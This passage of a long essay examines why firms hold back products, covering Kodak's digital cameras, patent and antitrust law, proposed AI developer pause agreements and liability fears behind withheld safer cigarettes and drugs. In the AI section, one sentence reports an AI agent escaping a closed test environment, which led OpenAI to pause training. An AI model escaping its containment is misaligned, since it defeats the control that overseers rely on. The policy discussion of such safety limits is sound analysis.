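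The best evidence that Kodak wasn't hiding a saleable product comes from Japanese companies that had no film business to protect. Sony showed a prototype of its Mavica, an electronic still camera, in 1981 and expected to charge about $660. It took six more years to bring the camera to market, at an American price of $4,000. Canon began selling its system before Sony, in 1986, but a photography magazine compared the prints to pictures on low-quality newsprint, and the printer cost another $6,500.

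| Camera | Year | Pixels | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasson's prototype | 1975 | 10,000 | Not for sale |
| Sony Mavica prototype | 1981 | 279,300 | $660 (Sony's estimate) |
| Canon RC-701 | 1986 | 380,000 | $2,595 |
| Kodak DCS | 1991 | About 1.3 million | $20,000 to $25,000 |
| Kodak DCS Pro 14n | 2002 | 14 million | $4,995 |

The managers were wrong to believe that nobody would want to look at photographs on a screen, but their decision didn't depend on that belief. Even an enthusiastic manager could not have sold Sasson's camera to the public in 1976. Sasson himself thought of it as a distant possibility.

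Kodak didn't drop the idea either. It had set 22 researchers to work on electronic sensors in 1972, and by 1978 it was forecasting that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, which is roughly what happened. The prototype stayed out of public view until 2001, but Kodak obtained a patent on the invention in December 1978, so anyone could read how the camera worked.

### The camera of 1989

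In the late 1980s Sasson worked on a machine that compressed photographs to send them over a telephone line. He realised that the machine already contained most of a digital camera. He took the idea of building one to Robert Hills, a senior camera designer, who agreed to help as long as the result looked and behaved like a real camera. A team of probably fewer than ten people built about half a dozen cameras by hand.

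Digital Camera Museum's *Kodak D-5000 (1989)* lists autofocus, interchangeable lenses, memory card slots and a colour sensor of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, or about 1.3 million in total. BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* gives 1.2 million. The camera could also take several pictures in quick succession and compress them afterwards.

Sasson and Hills showed the camera to the marketing department for professional photography and asked whether the department could sell it. Sasson remembers the answer as "yeah, we can, but we won't" if it meant losing the sale of a single film camera. In the account Sasson gave the New York Times, which Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* retells, the marketers were afraid of losing sales of film itself. That account makes more sense, because Kodak earned far more from film than from cameras.

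Kodak's refusal to sell the camera passes the decision test, since the people who could have sold it knew that it worked and chose not to. There is also no sign of a legal obstacle. It is harder to say whether customers would have paid enough for the camera.

Sasson doesn't mention a price, but it would have been high. One of Kodak's subsidiaries was already selling a stationary black-and-white camera with a similar number of pixels for between $11,500 and $18,000. The DCS, which Kodak launched for professionals in 1991, cost at least $20,000. Kodak sold 974 of them by 1994, for about $20 million to $24 million in total. So a camera like Sasson and Hills's had buyers, mainly newspapers and government agencies that needed pictures quickly. Those sales may not have covered the cost of developing it. But the marketers apparently thought they could sell it, and they objected because it would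 hurt film sales, which the market test doesn't count. On balance, the camera probably passes that test.

### How much did Kodak hold back?

The evidence for the refusal is weaker than in the AT&T case, where managers wrote down their reasons at the time. It rests on the memory of one engineer, Sasson, who was disgusted by the decision and described it publicly about 30 years later. But his story fits what other Kodak engineers remember. Jim McGarvey, who built digital cameras in another division, which served the government, says in *The Hawkeye II Integrated Imaging Accessory* that Kodak called his 1989 camera an "accessory" to make it seem less of a threat to film.

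McGarvey's work also complicates the story, because it means Kodak was offering digital cameras to some customers while refusing to sell them to others. His team had already built one for a government customer in 1987 and 1988. It looked like an ordinary 35mm camera, with most of the electronics hidden in a shoulder bag. By April 1990 a later model was being used to photograph a suspected cocaine smuggler from a patrol aircraft over the Atlantic. Sasson told the New York Times that his camera "never saw the light of day", but the Digital Camera Museum, drawing on McGarvey's history, says the government division offered it to customers too. In its list of specifications, however, the museum says the camera was never marketed, so perhaps nobody bought one.

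For everyone else, the delay lasted about two years. The DCS of 1991 fitted Kodak's electronics to a Nikon film camera and stored the pictures in a separate unit, so it was clumsier than what Sasson and Hills had built. But anyone could buy it for $20,000, and McGarvey says in *The Electro-Optic Camera* that no other company sold a digital camera of this type until Nikon did in 1999.

It isn't clear why the company changed its mind. Fuji had shown a digital camera in 1989 and Dycam, a small firm, sold one in 1990, so Kodak may have decided that others would enter the market anyway. Government customers had also shown that the cameras were useful. The market was still tiny. In 1994 Kodak built a cheaper model for Apple, the QuickTake 100, which sold 80,000 in its first year, about eight times as many digital cameras as all manufacturers had sold until then. The product Kodak held back in 1989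 would therefore have sold to perhaps a few hundred photographers a year.

There may have been one more case. In 1987 Kodak launched a set of machines for viewing, storing and transmitting electronic pictures, but it didn't include a camera. According to a note in Vinokurova and Kapoor, Kodak had developed one but never marketed it. The note gives no reason. Rivals were selling such cameras at the time, though not very many.

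### What film was worth

By the 1890s, Kodak's founder, George Eastman, had decided that the company would sell cameras cheaply and make its money on film. He thought every camera would use at least twenty rolls. Kodak's executives later considered film even more profitable than medicines, at a time when prescription drugs had profit margins of 30 to 35 percent.

A newspaper photographer who switched to a digital camera would stop buying film from Kodak. In 1989 Sasson believed that Kodak was ahead of Sony and Canon but that they would quickly catch up. If he was right, the replacement effect gave Kodak a reason to delay selling a digital camera, but only for a short time.

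Many shops depended on film too. Customers made three visits for each roll, to buy it, drop it off for developing and collect the prints, and they often bought something else each time. Photofinishing was one of the two or three most profitable activities for many retail chains. Managers asked Sasson in 1976 what the shops would do without it, and he suggested that they could sell batteries instead.

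Loyalty to existing customers could make Kodak hesitate even when its own sales were safe. Sasson later led the engineering of a shop kiosk for copying photographs. It printed on materials that only Kodak could make, with a margin of about 70 percent, so it looked like the kind of business Eastman had recommended. The American and European sales regions still resisted it because wedding photographers made money by selling extra prints, and their clients could now make their own copies. Those regions gave in only after the Australian region began making a lot of money from the kiosk. The replacement effect can't explain this resistance, because the kiosk threatened the photographers' income more than Kodak's.

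In 1989, CBS News used Kodak's new transmitter to send pictures of the Tiananmen Square protests out of China, and then wanted to run a story about the machine. Kodak's managers agreed only on condition that the story didn't mention Kodak, because they didn't want to annoy photographers who worked with film.

### Chemists and electronics

Kodak was mainly a chemical company. In 1970 its central laboratory in Rochester employed 548 chemists and 28 electrical engineers. These were researchers, not the managers who decided what to sell, but the numbers suggest whose expertise Kodak valued. By 1986 Kodak had built the first sensor with more than a million pixels, so a shortage of electrical engineers can't explain why it refused to sell the camera three years later.

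The company's background probably mattered more to how managers judged a picture. They compared every electronic camera with 35mm film, which was bound to make it look poor. When Kodak announced its record-breaking sensor, the head of photographic products pointed out that a single frame of film still held 15 times as much information. A newspaper that needed a picture before its deadline might not have minded the lower quality.

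The same thinking led Kodak to products that combined film with electronics. With its Photo CD, which went on sale in 1992, customers shot ordinary film and got back their negatives and a disc of high-quality digital copies. Ray DeMoulin, who ran professional products, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that "if you want the highest quality, you need film as the input". Canon was aiming for a fully digital system. DeMoulin was right about quality in 1991, but his strategy also protected Kodak's film business, so it is hard to tell how much of it was self-interest. Sony and Canon could be more open-minded because neither depended on film for its income. For Sony, an electronic camera was an extension of its video business.

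### Shih's defence of Kodak

Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in 1997 and ran its digital division, writes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital photography was replacing film. He rejects the popular story that the company failed to see the change coming. In his view, its managers had no good way to respond.

Film was very hard to make. A factory had to coat a moving sheet of plastic five feet wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet a minute and in complete darkness. Only Fuji and Agfa could seriously compete with Kodak. Digital cameras used general-purpose semiconductor technology, and suppliers sold the components to anyone. Shih says that a good engineer could buy the parts and build a camera. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the market with over 250 models. This competition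 kept profits low for everyone, including Sony.

Kodak is unlikely to have been trying to suppress the technology, given how much it spent developing it. One stock analyst put the company's losses on electronic photography at $200 million to $400 million a year in 1992, much more than the DCS ever brought in. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, later said that Kodak had expected digital photography to arrive sooner than it did.

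Shih's account is convincing about the years he saw, but it barely covers 1989, eight years before he arrived. Stephen Waybright, a reader of the article who had worked on digital imaging at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, replied that the real damage came in those earlier years, when the strategy was to grow digital products "only where it was not potentially parasitic to film". Sasson says the marketers told him something very similar. Shih and Waybright may both be right, since a company can invest heavily in a new technology and still steer it away from its most profitable customers.

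Shih also concedes that some people inside the company resisted the move to digital. Thousands of employees in the film business lacked the skills for digital work, and most of them knew it. Some senior managers felt entitled to jobs in the new businesses or wanted to control how Kodak sold digital products. Until 2003 Kodak kept its digital division separate, partly to protect it from such disputes. Shih thinks critics exaggerate how far Kodak held back digital products to protect film, though he ran the digital division and had an interest in saying so.

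### Patents, market share and bankruptcy

The patent on Hills and Sasson's rejected camera became very valuable. Sasson had persuaded Hills to file for it, and it described how most later digital cameras of this type would work. In the 2000s Kodak used it and three other important patents to demand licence fees from other manufacturers. Sasson doesn't know the exact total but puts it in the billions, and says Kodak earned far more from licensing than from selling digital cameras. Some accounts wrongly credit this income to the patent on the 1975 prototype, which Kodak applied for in 1977 and which expired in the 1990s, before digital cameras sold in large numbers.

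The patents brought in money but didn't keep competitors out. Despite its late start, Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, with more than 20 percent in 2004, according to BGR. But this lead earned Kodak very little. Its digital photography business didn't break even until 2003, a year after digital cameras had begun to outsell film cameras. In the third quarter of 2005 alone, the company's film sales fell by 20 percent.

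Kodak then looked for another product that, like film, customers would have to keep buying. It chose printer ink and launched its own inkjet printers in 2007. Apple introduced the iPhone the same year. As smartphones spread, people stopped buying separate cameras and stopped printing most of their pictures. Kodak was paying to build up the printer business while it closed film factories, and it ran short of cash. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

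Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that fear of losing film sales probably influenced some decisions but can't by itself explain Kodak's decline. The company's other attempts to replace film also went badly. In 1988 it paid $5.1 billion, mostly borrowed, for a drug company that it sold off in pieces six years later. Kodak's serious misjudgement about photography, if it made one, was believing that people would keep printing their pictures. Launching the 1989 camera earlier might have won it some loyal newspaper photographers, but would not have given it a product to sell them that was as profitable as film.

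## What do patent and competition law allow a firm to hold back?

In the United States, a firm acting alone may leave a patented invention unused for almost any reason. Many other countries let an authority license an unused invention to someone else, but this rarely happens. Rivals who agree to hold products back take a much greater legal risk. AI developers who agreed to limit their models would probably face the same risk, even if their aim was safety.

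### A machine for making paper bags

The American rule comes from *Continental Paper Bag Company v. Eastern Paper Bag Company*, a 1908 U.S. Supreme Court case about machines that made self-opening square bags. William Liddell had patented an improvement to these machines, a mechanism that spread open one end of a folded paper tube and folded it down into a diamond shape. Eastern owned the patent but kept making bags on its older machines. When Continental began using a machine similar to Liddell's, Eastern asked for an injunction to stop it. Continental replied that the courts should not help a company that was suppressing its own invention.

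The Court ruled for Eastern. It saw nothing unreasonable in a company wanting to avoid the expense of re-equipping its factory, and there was no sign that bags had become scarcer or more expensive. But the justices left open whether a court might refuse an injunction in a case where the public had more at stake.

Eastern had an ordinary commercial reason not to use the new machines if installing them would have cost more than they saved. But Continental evidently thought such a machine was worth having, and Eastern's patent kept Continental from using one.

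### Justice Douglas's objection

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe* (1945), a case about a machine that cut the stems off pears, then split, peeled and cored them for canning. The inventor applied for one patent on the whole machine and another on the same machine without the splitting knife. He wanted the second patent because a competitor could otherwise leave out the knife, have workers split the pears by hand, and copy everything else. An appeals court refused it because it found that he did not intend to make the version without the knife.

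The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. The majority repeated that a patent stays valid even if its owner never uses the invention. It reasoned that Congress knew how to require use, because it had required it of foreign inventors in 1832. Congress later repealed that condition, and it had since declined many proposals to cancel unused patents or force their owners to license them. The majority also pointed out that an inventor without a patent can keep the invention secret, while a patent owner has to publish a full description that anybody can use once the patent expires.

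Justice William Douglas, joined by two others, thought it was "time to be rid of that rule". The US Constitution allows patents in order to promote progress, and he could not see how suppressing an invention promoted it. He asked whether the owner of a patent on a cure for a "dread disease" could keep it from patients for seventeen years, the term of a patent at the time, and saw no difference in principle between that case and any other. He also argued that the right to suppress was fairly new. As late as 1886, a judge had ruled that owners must use their patents or let others use them on reasonable terms.

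Douglas wanted courts to refuse a patent to anyone who clearly planned to suppress the invention. If a patent had already been granted, he thought anybody should be able to use the invention for a reasonable royalty. He made an exception for inventors who had not yet found the money to start production.

The disease example is hard to answer, but Douglas's claim that suppression had "become commonplace" is weaker, because few patents in the later American inventor survey went unused purely to block rivals. The pear machine was also a poor example, because the inventor was already using the better version. Judges applying Douglas's rule would have to establish why an owner had left an invention unused, which even the inventor often doesn't know.

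In 1988 Congress sided with the majority. Under section 271(d)(4) of the Patent Act, a court may not deny a patent owner relief for infringement, or find that the owner misused the patent, because the owner has "refused to license or use any rights to the patent".

Courts have left some doubt about whether a refusal to license can break competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. In 1997 a US federal appeals court upheld a finding that Kodak had illegally monopolised the repair of its copiers by refusing to sell parts to independent repairers. Kodak said it was protecting its patents, but they covered only 65 of the thousands of parts. But in 2000, in a similar case against Xerox, another appeals court held that a refusal to license was lawful unless the owner had obtained the patent by fraud, brought a sham lawsuit or illegally tied the sale of one product to another. Neither company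 was withholding a new product, so the decisions give little help to customers who want an invention that its owner has shelved.

### Court orders after eBay

Until 2006, a patent owner who won an infringement case could nearly always get an injunction. MercExchange, a small company with a patent on a method of selling goods online, won a jury verdict against eBay, but the trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange didn't use the patent and was willing to license it. An appeals court reversed that decision under its general rule that the winner gets an injunction.

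In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the Supreme Court rejected both approaches. To get an injunction, a patent owner must now show that infringement causes it irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, that an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side, and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. An owner who doesn't use the patent can still meet this test. The Court gave the example of university researchers who would rather license an invention than raise money to make it themselves.

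If the judge refuses an injunction, the infringer usually pays for its use of the invention and carries on. The result is close to what Douglas wanted, except that the infringer has to risk a lawsuit first.

*Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016), by Christopher Seaman, examines how courts applied the *eBay* test up to 2013. Judges granted about 84 percent of injunction requests from patent owners who competed with the infringer, and about 21 percent of those from owners who did not.

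A firm that shelves an invention to protect an older product is normally in the first group. If Brook shelved its ten-year filter and a rival copied it, Brook would lose cartridge sales and could ask a judge to count that loss as harm. In 2014, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Trebro, a sod harvester maker that sold a competing machine but not the patented one. The eBay decision has therefore mostly weakened patent owners who sell nothing and done little to stop an incumbent from blocking a better version of its own product.

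### Countries that can license an unused patent

Most countries belong to the Paris Convention, a treaty on patents and trademarks. Article 5A lets each member country grant compulsory licences when a patent owner fails to use an invention. A compulsory licence lets someone else use the invention without the owner's consent, normally for a royalty. Nobody can apply for one until three years after the patent is granted or four years after the patent application is filed, whichever is later. The authority must refuse if the owner has a legitimate reason for not using the invention. A country may cancel the patent only if licensing proves insufficient, and no sooner than two years after the first licence is granted.

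India also requires owners to report whether they are using their patents, every year until 2024 and every three years since. These reports could give researchers a public record of unused patents, which other countries lack, but owners have often ignored the requirement. In *Patent Working Requirements and Complex Products* (2018), Contreras, Lakshané and Lewis looked for the reports on mobile phone patents and found only about a fifth of those that owners should have filed. Almost none contained useful information. An owner with thousands of patents may not know which ones a particular phone uses.

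India granted its first compulsory licence in 2012, allowing the drug company Natco to make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. A decade later it was still the only one of its kind. Bayer was charging about 280,000 rupees for a month's supply, and Natco offered to sell it for 8,800. Bayer was selling the drug rather than shelving it, but it supplied too few patients, at a price most Indians could not afford.

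Germany has also been cautious. Its patent court granted its first compulsory licence in 1991, but the country's highest civil court overturned it four years later. In 2016 the patent court let Merck keep selling an HIV drug despite a patent owned by Shionogi, which didn't sell the drug itself. That case is closer to the situation that worried Douglas, although Merck had developed the drug and was already selling it.

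These powers may have some effect even if authorities rarely use them, because an owner may agree to a licence to avoid a hearing. But an applicant has to pay for a legal case, cannot demand to be the only licensee, and doesn't get the owner's unwritten know-how. Stricter enforcement also has a drawback, since firms in Weeds's model may put off research if they must use their inventions.

### When AT&T had to license everything

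The best evidence on compulsory licensing comes from AT&T. In 1949 the US government sued it for monopolising telephone equipment through its manufacturer, Western Electric. Under the 1956 settlement AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000, without royalties. It could charge a reasonable fee for later patents.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured the settlement's effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They counted how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's, and compared this with citations to other owners' patents from the same years and fields. The two groups had followed a similar path before the settlement, but afterwards other companies built on AT&T's patents more often. In a 2017 version of the study, the increase was about 17 percent over the first five years, mostly from young and small companies.

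The increase was measurable only outside telecommunications, because AT&T still controlled who could sell telephone equipment. A free licence to make answering machines, for example, would have been of little use to a manufacturer whose customers were not allowed to connect them to the telephone network.

This study is evidence about licensing in general, since AT&T was using many of the patents itself. It is also hard to know how other firms would respond. AT&T kept up its research after the settlement, but it had a secure income from telephone calls. A company that depends on its patents might cut back.

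### Acting alone and acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits a firm from monopolising a market by improper means. Deciding not to launch a product is not normally improper, so Brook could shelve its ten-year filter even if it had the whole market. But it could not agree with a rival to shelve both firms' new filters.

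The difference makes economic sense. Brook has more reason to launch its filter if a rival might launch one too, and a binding agreement between the two firms would remove that pressure.

A firm can also break the law by buying a competing product. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Questcor did so when it bought the rights to the rival drug Synacthen. In 2017 Questcor's successor agreed to pay $100 million and license the rights to another company.

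The clearest American case of rivals accused of jointly holding back a technology is the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit against the carmakers. In 1955 the carmakers had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charge. The department alleged that they had also agreed that no company would install a new device before the others. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls until the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers fitted their own in time.

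The carmakers settled without admitting anything. They agreed to license their patents royalty-free and promised not to coordinate delays in future. Because they settled, no court decided whether the government's account was right. But the California episode suggests that the companies could have moved faster, since they did so once customers could get a substitute elsewhere.

European law treats such agreements similarly. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. All three companies had the technology to clean the gases better than the law required, so meeting the legal standard did not excuse their agreement to go no further.

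### Could AI developers agree to hold models back?

Patent law has little effect on whether an AI developer releases a model. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and keep its workings secret, so neither Douglas's rule nor a compulsory licence would give anybody access. Antitrust law matters much more, because several developers now want to coordinate.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes these limits as a way to keep people in control while development continues. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards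 before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It does not propose a first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

An agreement to limit AI development would go further than withholding, since an untrained model isn't yet a working technology. But developers may already have finished models that exceed the limit, and they would be agreeing to keep those off the market.

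OpenAI could lawfully adopt the limits by itself. It says that in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. This is a sensible reason to want an agreement, but the agreement creates the legal problem.

Under the rule of reason, American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, without considering the firms' reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In each, a developer would stop work on a model that failed tests for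 dangerous abilities, and other developers would stop work on similar models.

| Version | Why the others pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to do so | Considerable, but easier to defend |
| Agreement | They have promised each other | High |
| Legal requirement | The law requires it | None |

OpenAI's proposal could become any of these, depending on who sets the limits and how. If the developers simply signed a contract, it would fall in the third row. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the central difficulty is that a pause works only if developers make firm commitments, check on each other and punish cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

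AI developers who agreed to a pause for safety reasons might still break competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on price competition among its members, which the association defended by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. That distinction isn't clean, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer. A better distinction may be that the engineers banned all competitive bidding, whereas an AI pause could be limited to models that had failed a test.

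In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

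Their case looks hard to prove with public statements alone. As Felstead notes, courts have held that competitors do not violate Section 1 by reacting to each other without agreeing. Several executives may endorse an idea without promising to act on it. A signed set of limits, like the one OpenAI now proposes, would be much better evidence of an agreement.

### Exemption, guidance or a law?

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that developers could begin without one. AI companies have sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" refers to keeping competitors out. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he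 would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

It is reasonable to suspect the motives of leading developers who ask for an exemption from competition law. They would gain if an agreed limit also stopped smaller firms from catching up, and the carmakers' case shows that a shared technical programme can become a way to avoid competing. But the request doesn't prove a bad motive, because developers who sincerely wanted a joint pause would need legal protection too.

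In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the authorities to explain what cooperation they would accept. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Justice Department can already review a planned arrangement and tell the companies whether it intends to challenge the plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

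Antitrust guidance would be most useful for joint testing and research, which don't require anyone to hold back a product. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its comments to the authorities, cites this as a sign that antitrust worries may limit cooperation. But the companies might have withheld their unreleased models anyway to protect trade secrets.

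Guidance would offer much less protection for an agreement to pause. Customers and state governments could still sue, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect triple damages. The safest solution would be a law requiring every developer to stop at the same point, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest answer but the least likely in the near term.

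### Do AI laws require or forbid a release?

The main AI laws don't require developers to release a model, and they seldom forbid a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model when they release it, but they don't need the state's permission to release it. Developers write their own frameworks and can revise them, but they have to follow them. A company that has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards could therefore be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise.

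New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped the ban from the final law.

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the Commission did so, the model's absence from Europe would not count as withholding under the legal test.

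A company that keeps a product out of a market because it finds the rules burdensome is still making a choice, unlike one whose product is banned. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model for images and text in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. No authority had banned the model, and Meta offered it elsewhere.

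## Can fear of lawsuits keep a safer product off the market?

Fear of lawsuits can give a firm a reason to hold back a safer product, and it is probably part of why the tobacco company Liggett dropped a less harmful cigarette around 1979. But a firm that keeps selling the more harmful version risks lawsuits too. That risk is often small, because courts make it hard to win a case over a product that never went on sale. In August 2026, California's highest court refused to hold a drug company liable for developing a safer drug too slowly.

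### The safer product as evidence

A customer who sues over a badly designed product often has to show that the maker could have designed it more safely. As Givelber (2005) points out in *Pure Smoke*, the maker isn't at fault for failing to make a product safer if nobody can. Once the maker sells a safer version, anyone injured by the old one can cite the new one as evidence that a safer design was possible.

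American courts have long recognised this problem. If a guest falls down a dark staircase and the owner installs a light the next day, the guest can't use the light to prove that the owner was careless. But the rule has many exceptions. The guest may mention the light to show that installing one was feasible, and the question of feasibility is hard to avoid in product lawsuits.

A new product carries legal risks of its own. Some critics say carmakers avoid radical designs because these are harder to defend in court, though Givelber notes that direct evidence of such effects is hard to find.

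Fear of lawsuits can also push a firm to release a safer product. If the firm knows of a safer design and keeps selling the old one, it may have to pay everyone the old one later injures. It may also owe punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the firm.

Suppose Brook's old cartridges have made 1,000 customers ill, and each could win $100,000 in court. Each has a 10 percent chance of winning while no safer cartridge is known. Brook then develops a harmless one. Selling it would raise that chance to 30 percent and cost Brook an extra $20 million on average. If Brook keeps it secret and goes on selling the old cartridge, another 500 customers will fall ill, but with their chance of winning still at 10 percent, their lawsuits will cost Brook only $5 million on average.

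But the secret might come out. The first 1,000 customers would then have the same 30 percent chance of winning as if Brook had launched the new cartridge. Suppose the other 500 would each have a 50 percent chance of winning $300,000, including punitive damages. Brook would pay an extra $95 million in all. Leaving aside profits, it should release the safer cartridge if it thinks the chance of discovery is more than one in six.

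An entrant has no past customers, so it would have no reason to fear the $20 million. Fear of lawsuits therefore works rather like the replacement effect, and it should be strongest in a company that has sold a harmful product for decades.

### Liggett's palladium cigarette

In the 1950s the researcher Ernst Wynder painted condensed cigarette smoke on the skin of mice and produced tumours. The cigarette maker Liggett hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little to repeat the experiment, which gave the same result. Liggett then began looking for a safer cigarette. According to SourceWatch's *Project XA*, it spent twelve years and $15 million on a cigarette containing palladium nitrate, a catalyst that made the tobacco burn more completely. SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette* reports that the smoke caused fewer tumours and that the palladium did not linger in the blood.

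James Mold, who led the project, later testified in a New Jersey lawsuit that Liggett had abandoned the cigarette for fear of litigation. SourceWatch's *James D. Mold* quotes him as saying the company felt that selling it "would seriously indict them". A leading Liggett researcher also said the cigarette was ready for market in 1979, when the company dropped it "on the advice of lawyers".

Lawrence Meyer, a former lawyer for Liggett, testified against the industry in a case brought by Washington state. The Seattle Times' *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research* describes his testimony as about "conspiracy and threats". Cigarette makers had "hotly denied" the accusation his testimony was expected to support, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*.

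Pressure from competitors is an alternative explanation. In the mid-1980s, lawyers for another tobacco company, R.J. Reynolds (RJR), wrote that Liggett had cancelled the cigarette "because of fear of litigation and pressure exerted by its competitors". They added that Liggett had used its patent to keep the invention from others. RJR's lawyers were preparing for lawsuits, so they may have been describing an argument they expected to face. But Givelber says the companies apparently had a "gentleman's agreement" not to produce a safer cigarette, although they often ignored it. If that agreement was the main reason Liggett cancelled the cigarette, the case is closer to the carmakers' alleged pact on pollution controls.

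In 1988, a New Jersey court considered a claim that cigarette companies had failed to sell a safer cigarette, but it did not decide why Liggett had dropped its own. Antonio Cipollone had sued Liggett and two other companies over the death of his wife, Rose, who had smoked since 1942. According to Becker's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1990), the opinion in a later appeal, the trial judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence that the absence of safer cigarettes had caused her death. Such cigarettes had become feasible only in the mid-1970s, after she had smoked for about thirty years, and she had given up Liggett's brands in 1968. The jury rejected a separate claim that the companies had conspired to hide the dangers of smoking.

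In 2008, New York's highest court added another obstacle when it dismissed a claim over ordinary cigarettes in *Rose v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* because the plaintiffs had not shown that smokers would accept cigarettes with much less tar and nicotine. This is very hard to show if no company has tried to sell them. Together, these rulings suggest that a tobacco company risked fairly little by keeping a safer cigarette in the laboratory.

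### Would smokers have bought it?

Liggett's cigarette might not have sold well. Givelber writes that later cigarettes of this kind never became popular, either because they lacked taste or because smokers didn't know about the supposed health benefits. Tobacco companies could hardly advertise those benefits while denying that ordinary cigarettes caused disease. They also feared that health claims would bring regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and make smokers worry about their usual brands.

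It's also uncertain how much safer the cigarette would have been for people. Painting smoke residue on mice doesn't show how people will smoke. Low-tar cigarettes turned out to be no healthier, apparently because smokers inhaled them more vigorously.

Fear of lawsuits did not stop every company. In the 1980s RJR developed Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it. Its lawyers prepared arguments that developing Premier did not put RJR at fault for not doing so earlier. Premier was not a success, and the American Medical Association led a campaign for the FDA to regulate it as a drug. Givelber concludes that worries about regulation and sales may have mattered more than lawsuits. In Liggett's case, the testimony about lawyers is fairly strong evidence that legal fears played a part, but the company might have launched the cigarette anyway if it had expected large sales.

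### Gilead's two HIV drugs

Patients in California tried instead to use lawsuits to hold a firm liable for keeping a safer product off the market. Their case concerned two forms of the HIV drug tenofovir, both made by Gilead Sciences. The FDA approved the first, TDF, in 2001. It became a mainstay of HIV treatment, but it could damage the kidneys and bones. Gilead designed the second, TAF, to work at a lower dose.

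Gilead compared TAF with TDF in a trial that lasted 14 days and involved 30 people, 20 of whom took TAF. In 2004 it announced that it had stopped developing TAF. It resumed development in 2010 and won approval in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

About 24,000 TDF users sued Gilead, alleging that it knew TAF was safer and could have had it on the market by 2006, but held it back to protect sales of TDF. They claimed that Gilead timed the launch so it could promote TAF as an improvement just before cheap generic TDF arrived.

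Gilead replied that the trial had not shown TAF to be better. According to Groban's opinion for the California Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), the company said a superior drug would have attracted new patients and brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013, while a drug that was no better would only have taken sales from TDF. Gilead said it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living longer, and ageing patients were more prone to bone loss and kidney problems.

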